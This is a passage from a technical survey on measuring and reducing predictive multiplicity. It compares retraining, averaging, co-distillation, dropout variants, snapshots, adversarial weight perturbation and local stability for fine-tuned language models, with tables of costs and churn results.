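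### Repeating the largest training runs

Even 75 runs are infeasible for the largest language models. Epoch AI has estimated the resources used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The last column multiplies these estimates by 100.

| Resource | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time on NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 246 million hours | 24.6 billion hours |
| Cost | $490 million | $49 billion |
| Electricity | 310 gigawatt-hours | 31,000 gigawatt-hours |
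| Water | 750 million litres | 75 billion litres |
| Carbon dioxide | 150,000 tons | 15 million tons |

A cluster of one million H100s would need 2.8 years for the 100 runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Even at that rate, the $49 billion for the 100 runs is more than a year's spending. Five thousand runs would cost about $2.5 trillion.

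The companies' own figures are harder to use. A life-cycle analysis by the French company Mistral, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, puts the emissions of its model Mistral Large 2 at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but this covers 18 months of use as well as training. One hundred training runs would therefore emit somewhat less than 2 million tonnes.

Frontier training runs keep getting more expensive. According to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a single run would use 100 times as much computation as Grok 4 in just under three years. Cheaper electricity would help little, since Epoch AI found that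 energy was only 2–6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

The richest companies can afford a few repeats. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Repeating all of those runs once would have added about 10% to that total, and repeating them nine times would have nearly doubled it. A single repeat would give a rough estimate of average churn. Repeating only the fine-tuning costs far less, and it uncovered most of the disagreement for models like BERT.

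### Averaging the runs

A researcher who has paid for m runs can also use them to reduce multiplicity. The simplest way is to run all m networks on an input and average their scores. If the runs are independent and the score has variance σ² across seeds, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\,(m\,\sigma^2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

For example, if the standard deviation of the score is 0.14 across single runs, it is 0.014 across averages of 100 runs. The researcher can estimate σ² from the same runs, and so work out how stable the average is without training more networks.

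Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, analyse a related method called subbagging. Each of V runs gets a new seed and its own random subsample of the training data. Averaging then divides the combined variance from seeds and subsamples by V. Suppose a researcher builds two such averages from separate random draws. Williams and Schuler prove that the chance of their scores differing by d or more on any of k inputs is at most δ if

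$$V \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{d^2}\left(4v^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}d\right),$$

where v² is the largest variance of a single run's score on any of those inputs. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, so a researcher can always calculate the worst case in advance. For one input, with d and δ both set to 0.1, it is 320 runs. Covering 10,000 inputs at once takes about 1,300 runs, but reducing d to 0.01 for a single input takes about 30,000.

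A test of the 320-run case used artificial data, with 100 training examples and a network of 20 hidden units. On the one test input, 75% of pairs of seeds gave scores more than 0.1 apart without subbagging, and none did with it. The test is small, but the proof covers any method whose predictions stay within fixed limits.

Averaging steadies scores more reliably than it steadies decisions. Suppose an input's long-run average score is 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5, and its standard deviation across single runs is 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 47% of single runs predict yes, compared with 24% of the averages of 100 runs. Averaging also can't correct mistakes that all the runs share. Anyone who deploys the average has to run all m networks for every prediction.

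### Co-distillation

Distillation avoids the extra cost of predictions by training one network to imitate the average of several. With an average of two networks, this takes three training runs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared it with co-distillation, which trains two networks side by side and then keeps only one. Their version minimizes

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_1(x_i)\,\|\,f_2(x_i)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_2(x_i)\,\|\,f_1(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

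where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two networks, $L$ is the usual loss, $f_1(x_i)$ and $f_2(x_i)$ are the networks' scores for training example i, and n is the number of examples. The bracket is zero when the two networks give identical scores, and β sets how strongly training penalizes differences. They also combined it with their confidence penalty, which had reduced churn only slightly on its own. To measure churn, they repeated the whole procedure ten times with new seeds and compared the networks they kept.

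| Method | Training cost | Churn, CIFAR-100 | Churn, ImageNet | Churn, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 26.77% | 15.22% | 14.30% |
| Distillation from two networks | 3× | 18.86% | 12.92% | 9.80% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 17.70% | 11.45% | 8.49% |
| Co-distillation with confidence penalty | 2× | 17.09% | 11.05% | 7.79% |

Co-distillation reduced churn more than ordinary distillation did on all three datasets, and it required less training compute. Higher accuracy explains only part of the reduction in churn. On CIFAR-100, co-distillation without the confidence penalty cut the error rate by about an eighth, from 26.7% to 23.4%, but cut churn by a third.

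Training takes more compute than the table suggests, because the published figures come from the penalty strengths that gave the lowest churn. A developer who doesn't know the best β in advance has to train extra networks to find it. Co-distillation makes the models from one recipe more similar, but it doesn't shrink the Rashomon set, so an applicant rejected by the resulting model might still have been accepted by an equally accurate model from another recipe.

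## Cheaper ways to generate alternative models

Retraining needs a full training run for every model. Other methods use less compute by training one network, or a few, and deriving the other models from it. They add random noise to the finished weights, adjust the weights to change the network's predictions, or save several versions of the network during a single training run. Models made by adding noise often disagree more than retrained models do on small tabular networks, but they disagree less on larger image networks because they stay close to the network they came from.

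### Adding noise to a trained network

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* introduced the best-known substitute for retraining, which uses dropout to explore the Rashomon set. Others have since adopted this method, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends it because it needs much less computation than retraining.

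The researcher starts with one trained network and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by a random factor drawn for that unit, which produces a new network, or variant. In Gaussian dropout, the factors come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α, so with α = 0.01 a typical factor is 0.9 or 1.1. In Bernoulli dropout, each factor is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which removes some units. The researcher discards any variant whose loss is more than ε above the starting network's, runs the rest on every input, and computes the usual measures of multiplicity from their scores. Because no step involves training, each variant takes little more computation than a pass over the evaluation data.

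Apicella and colleagues changed the dropout masks during training, which takes a full training run per model. The method here adds the noise after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) had already used dropout on trained networks to estimate uncertainty, but they kept every variant, however inaccurate. On the Credit Approval data, with α = 0.21 and ε = 0.005, applying the tolerance reduced the 80th percentile of the score variance from 0.0012 across all variants to 0.0003 across those that passed.

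Adding noise to a ridge regression model can produce alternatives that retraining does not. In the earlier example with one weight, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is within the tolerance, but retraining always returns 0.5. Gaussian dropout with α = 0.01 multiplies the weight by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 95% of the resulting weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and their predictions for an input of 3 cover most of the range the tolerance allows, from 1.2 to 1.8.

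The researcher's choice of α therefore also determines how often each variant occurs, which affects the share p of variants that classify an input as positive, and with it μ(x). In retraining, the shares come from the training procedure. So dropout is better suited to measures that depend on extremes, such as ambiguity and the viable prediction range, than to churn or μ(x).

### How noise, width and depth affect the loss

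The method works only if enough variants stay within ε. Proposition 4 of *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* bounds the increase in loss for a network with K layers of weights. With probability at least 1−ρ,

$$L(W_D)-L(W^*) \;\le\; \frac{M^K\,\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}{\rho}\,\Big((m\alpha+1)^K-1\Big).$$

Here $W^*$ are the starting weights and $W_D$ are the weights after Gaussian dropout. $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of squared weights in any layer, $m$ is the number of units in the widest layer, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of an input. The loss is either the mean squared error or the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the scores and the correct answer.

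The proof tracks the noise through the network. In a layer of m units, the squared deviations of the noise factors from 1 add up to mα on average. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own, which gives one factor of (mα+1) per layer. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/ρ times its average with probability at most ρ, which turns this average into a probability bound.

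For small mα the last bracket is roughly Kmα, so doubling the noise or the width roughly doubles the bound. Depth has a stronger effect because K is an exponent. If mα is 0.1, the bracket is 0.10 for one layer, 0.21 for two and 0.61 for five, and it is then multiplied by $M^K$. Keeping the same bound therefore requires proportionally less noise per unit in a wider network, and even less in a deeper one.

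Experiments on the Adult Income data match the formula for depth but not for width. The same noise raised the loss more as the number of layers increased from one to five. Widening a single hidden layer from 200 to 1,000 units made no significant difference.

The bound is also far too loose to be useful for choosing α. For the main experiments, which used two layers of weights and 1,000 hidden units, the bracketed term is about 10,200 at α = 0.1, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Yet accuracy changed by only about one point, even at α = 0.6.

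The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it assumes that squared error rises by at most the squared change in the prediction. If the score for the correct class falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the squared change is 0.01, but the squared error rises by 0.11. These discrepancies largely cancel over a dataset when the starting network is at a minimum of the loss, so the formula may still predict the trends. The researcher still has to measure every variant's loss.

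### Dropout compared with retraining

The first six rows of this table are for networks with one hidden layer on tabular data. The last column gives the time per model for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a search method described below, divided by the time for one retraining run. The researchers did not time AWP on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Seconds per Gaussian dropout variant | Speed-up over one retraining run | AWP time relative to one retraining run |
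|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.063 | 306× | – |
| Bank Marketing | 0.220 | 35× | – |
| Credit Approval | 0.0019 | 268× | 20× |
| Dermatology | 0.0038 | 29× | 39× |
| Mammography | 0.0024 | 130× | 33× |
| Contraception | 0.0071 | 78× | 38× |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 4.10 | 118× | – |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet50) | 1.32 | 3,019× | – |

On the tabular data, measured multiplicity was usually higher with dropout than with retraining at the same tolerance. For Bank Marketing and Mammography, the viable prediction range and ambiguity from retraining were close to zero.

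Variants also met the tolerance more often than retrained networks on five of the datasets. With ε = 0.004, between 69% and 88% of the Gaussian variants met it on these datasets, compared with 2% to 81% of the retrained networks. On Contraception, with ε = 0.008, 96% of retrained networks met it, compared with 69% of variants.

Only 16 retrained networks passed on Credit Approval at ε = 0.004, while the researchers drew 100 dropout variants at each of 21 noise levels. Ambiguity and the viable prediction range rise with the number of models, so part of dropout's advantage may come from its larger sets. Comparing equal numbers of accepted models would separate the effect of dropout from that of set size.

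The speed-ups also leave out the time to train the starting network. That is reasonable for a bank that already has a model in use, but not for a study that starts without one. If training time is proportional to the number of passes through the data, the starting network for CIFAR-100 would take about 97 minutes to train, and 100 variants would take about two more. Including that time reduces the speed-up over 100 retraining runs from 3,019 times to about 67. On Bank Marketing it falls from 35 times to about four, because the starting network trained for 100 passes and the retrained ones for only one to nine.

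On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining with different seeds revealed more multiplicity than dropout did. The researchers attribute this to the many local minima of large networks, since new seeds lead to different minima while dropout noise explores only the area around one.

Both starting networks had low test accuracy: 81.6% for the VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% for the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-56s that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 reached 73%. Networks that make more mistakes can disagree on more images, so the gap between dropout and retraining may be a different size in well-trained networks.

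Dropout can still be useful where retraining is impractical. Among dropout variants of a YoloV3 detector, which draws boxes around people in photographs, those with average precision within 0.5% of the original's disagreed about the boxes on 30% to 50% of the test samples.

### Why separate runs differ more than samples around one solution

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) had already compared separate training runs with four ways of sampling around a single solution. It used three network designs on CIFAR-10 and also tested CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One method moved away from the trained weights in a random direction, and another applied dropout. The other two recorded the weights late in training, fitted a Gaussian to them and drew new weights from it. The "diagonal" version treats each weight separately, much like SWAG, and the "low-rank" version follows the main directions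 in which the weights moved together.

Every method produced networks whose predictions stayed close to those of the starting network, even when their weights had moved far away. Networks trained from different starting weights gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement in every comparison. The gap was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

Accuracy limits how far random changes can go. Suppose a variant gives the same answers as a starting network with accuracy a*, except that it changes a random share d of them to other classes. If its accuracy falls to a on a task with C classes, then

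$$d = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C\,a^*-1}.$$

With ten classes, a starting accuracy of 90% and a loss of one point, the formula gives a disagreement d of 1.1%. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, separately trained networks with 90% accuracy disagreed on 10.7% of the photographs, with no loss of average accuracy. Real samples disagree more than the formula predicts for the same loss of accuracy, because wrong answers are more likely to change than right ones, but they never matched separate runs in the tests by Fort and colleagues.

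Another test used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and showed them house numbers, for which none of the ten classes is correct. Fort and colleagues drew five networks with each method and measured how far their scores were from the group's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence of scores |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
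| Different points in one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank bell curve | 0.087 |
| Diagonal bell curve | 0.034 |

The Laplace approximation also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but uses the curvature of the loss to set its width. The less a weight affects the loss, the more it can vary. For ridge regression, the standard deviation of the predictions for an input x is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}$, which also sets the width of the Rashomon set's predictions, so the approximation would correctly rank inputs from least to most stable. In a deep network it describes only one basin of the loss surface, so it should share the weakness of the other local methods, although Fort and colleagues did not test it.

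Fort and colleagues found curved paths between trained networks in separate basins along which accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed. Training two networks and fitting a path between them could therefore produce many near-best models that adding noise to either network would miss. Fort and colleagues used the paths to study the loss surface, not to estimate multiplicity.

### Dropout on several retrained networks

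Combining the two methods is a simple remedy. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* tested this on CIFAR-10 with sets of 100 models, made up of 100 variants from one trained network, 50 from each of two, 25 from each of four, or 20 from each of five.

The spread of scores grew with the number of starting networks. The researchers report that the viable prediction range reached 0.5 for about 20% of the photographs with one starting network and about 50% with five. At the measured speeds, training five networks and generating 100 variants takes about 47 minutes, while retraining 100 times takes more than 13 hours.

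The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dropout noise, because it didn't include a comparison with five retrained networks without dropout, which might already have produced most of the spread. It also didn't include a comparison with 100 retrained networks, which would show how much the mixture still misses.

Fort and colleagues provide indirect evidence that both separate training and local sampling contribute. Averaging over samples around each of several separately trained networks improved accuracy more than using either method alone, and the separate runs accounted for more of the improvement.

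The same paper suggests two uses of dropout that depend on whether dropout variants can replace separate training runs. One is to average many variants of a network to reduce multiplicity, which made the result less variable on Adult Income. But the average stays close to the original network, so two developers who trained with different seeds would still get different averages.

The other is to apply dropout to each of five trained networks and deploy the one with the least estimated multiplicity. All five belong to the same Rashomon set, so an applicant's viable prediction range across that set is the same whichever network the bank deploys. A low estimate means that the network's predictions are robust to noise, which is a reason to prefer it, but not that its decisions are less arbitrary.

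### Several models from one run

Saving the network at several points in one run requires no extra training. Fort and colleagues found that versions saved during an ordinary run tend to agree with each other. A cyclic learning rate helps make them differ. The rate falls to zero, which lets the network settle, then jumps back up and moves the network away from that solution. The versions saved at the end of each cycle are called snapshots.

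Summers and Dinneen used this technique to make results less dependent on the seed. They trained ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes in five cycles and averaged the predictions of the five snapshots. They then repeated the whole procedure 100 times and measured the disagreement between the averages:

| What each run produced | Training cost | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1× | 10.7% |
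| Average of five snapshots | 1× | 6.1% |
| Average of two separate networks | 2× | 6.9% |
| Average of three separate networks | 3× | 5.5% |
| Average of five separate networks | 5× | 4.1% |

By this measure, five snapshots from one run are equivalent to between two and three separate networks. On ImageNet, snapshots reduced the disagreement between ResNet-18s from 20.7% to 14.4%. On MNIST, they made almost no difference (0.56% versus 0.55%).

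Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each test image also reduced disagreement, to 4.6% on CIFAR-10 when combined with snapshots. Both techniques require more computation for every prediction.

A study based on snapshots still underestimates the variation between runs. Fort and colleagues tested a related cyclic method that also adds noise during training, using three cycles of 50 epochs each on ResNet-18s. Networks from different cycles disagreed significantly less than separately trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suspect that the shared starting weights limit how far the cycles can diverge.

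### Searching for the most extreme predictions

Adversarial weight perturbation looks for disagreement on purpose. Hsu and Calmon developed it to estimate Rashomon Capacity, which depends on at most one model per class for each input. For an input x and a class k, AWP tries to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;[h_\theta(x)]_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le L(\theta^*)+\varepsilon,$$

where θ* holds the trained weights and $[h_\theta(x)]_k$ is the score for class k. Starting from θ*, the program changes the weights in small steps that raise this score, and stops when the loss reaches the limit. It then starts again from θ* for the next class. For a yes/no decision about one loan applicant, this gives one model that leans as far as possible towards approval and one that leans towards refusal.

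Hsu and Calmon found more multiplicity with AWP than with retraining in all four of their tests, which used income, recidivism and school-mathematics data and CIFAR-10. AWP also revealed more multiplicity than dropout or retraining in the later comparison on tabular data.

Hsu and Calmon describe AWP as less computationally intensive than retraining, which seems to contradict the later paper's timings, where AWP is 20 to 39 times slower per model. The number of inputs explains much of the difference. On Credit Approval, studying one applicant takes two searches of about 10 seconds each, less than the 51 seconds needed for 100 retraining runs. Studying all 164 applicants in the test set takes 328 searches, or about 56 minutes, while the 100 retraining runs still take 51 seconds because each retrained network can classify every applicant.

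AWP takes too long to run on large datasets. Adult Income, with 7,541 people in its test set, needs 15,082 searches. If each took 20 times as long as a retraining run, as on Credit Approval, the total would be about 68 days. The researchers left AWP out for Adult Income and Bank Marketing for this reason. A complete study of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test photographs and ten classes, would need 100,000 searches.

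AWP's results also need careful interpretation, because the tolerance applies to the average loss. Suppose a network gives an applicant's correct class a score of 0.9, and the search lowers it to 0.49. The loss on that applicant rises from 0.11 to 0.71. Over 164 applicants, this raises the average loss by only 0.0037, within a tolerance of 0.004. If a network is flexible enough to change one answer without disturbing the others, the search could therefore reverse almost any decision, and ambiguity would approach 100%.

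In that case, AWP would mostly show how flexible the network is, and many of the models it found might be unreachable by ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the final layer of a trained network also saves compute, but new seeds then change the model very little. With the other weights fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier with a convex loss, so every run ends near the same minimum. Summers and Dinneen's linear models hardly disagreed when only their starting weights varied.

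Training the whole network after replacing its last layer can produce very different models, as McCoy and colleagues found with BERT.

Methods that don't rely on seeds can still use a frozen network. The near-best weights for the last layer form roughly an ellipsoid, as in ridge regression, and a researcher can sample or search that ellipsoid directly. Either approach finds only models that share the same internal features.

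Some recent methods focus on network designs that are easier to interpret. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) finds many near-best versions of image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. The paper presents this as the first way to approximate the Rashomon set for computer vision, although Hsu and Calmon had searched for near-best CIFAR-10 networks three years earlier. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) covers networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a class.

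### Language models

For language models, running many variants of one model on the test data can take much longer than training that model. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models to make yes/no predictions from table rows written out as sentences. They propose a score called local stability, which needs only one fine-tuned model:

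$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lvert f(x)-f(x_i)\rvert.$$

Here f(x) is the model's score for its predicted class, and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are copies of the input, which the program makes by slightly altering the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The first term is the average score of the copies, and the second subtracts a penalty for how much their scores differ from the original's. If the original scores 0.90 and four copies score 0.95, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.50, the average is 0.75, the penalty is 0.175 and the stability is 0.575. A model can therefore be confident about an input and still have a low stability score for it.

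To test the score, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models on 128 examples from the Adult data. They then compared each method's ranking of the test inputs with a ranking by how much the 100 models disagreed on each input. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical.

| Method | Training (minutes) | Evaluation (minutes) | Correlation with pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
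| Retraining, 100 models | 456 | 94.7 | 1.00 |
| Confidence of one model | 4.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Dropout | 4.56 | 102 | 0.78 |
| AWP | 4.56 | 977.6 | 0.71 |
| Local stability | 4.56 | 19.4 | 0.96 |

Including evaluation, dropout was only about five times as fast as retraining, a much smaller speed-up than on CIFAR. Local stability was about 23 times as fast as retraining. AWP took almost twice as long as retraining because it has to check the loss on the whole test set at every step.

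In comparisons using 40 fine-tuned models, the advantage of local stability over confidence varied by dataset. On the Car dataset, local stability had a correlation of 0.91 with pairwise disagreement, compared with 0.26 for confidence. On German credit data, confidence did slightly better (0.57 against 0.54).

Local stability ranks inputs but doesn't estimate how often models disagree on them. A bank could use it to choose which applications to review, but not to report a churn rate.

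Hamman and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the fine-tuned models, the average model's score is at least S(x) − t with probability at least $1-e^{-kt^2/32}$, if the margin t is not too small. With the k = 30 copies they used and a margin of 0.3, the guaranteed probability is only 8%, and raising it to 95% takes about 1,070 copies. The experiments support the method much more strongly than this guarantee does.

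On a larger dataset of about 100,000 hospital records, one fine-tuning run took 3.5 hours, so 40 runs would have taken more than five days. Hamman and colleagues trained one model and found that 20% of its test predictions were confident but had low stability. They didn't retrain on this dataset, so they couldn't check whether those predictions would change with a new seed.

A small number of fine-tuned models may be a reasonable compromise. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines averaging with a local test like the one above. It averages several near-best models, then sends a case to a human expert if the average is close to the decision threshold or if the models' scores change too much when the input changes slightly.

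They judge a small group of models by how closely the cases it selects for expert review match those selected using the average of the whole Rashomon set. Groups of modest size came close. Compared with a single model, these groups let far fewer wrong predictions through without review and sent only moderately more cases to the experts. On some datasets, the risk of missing an error that the full set would have caught fell almost to zero.

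The full set can still miss errors that all its models make confidently.
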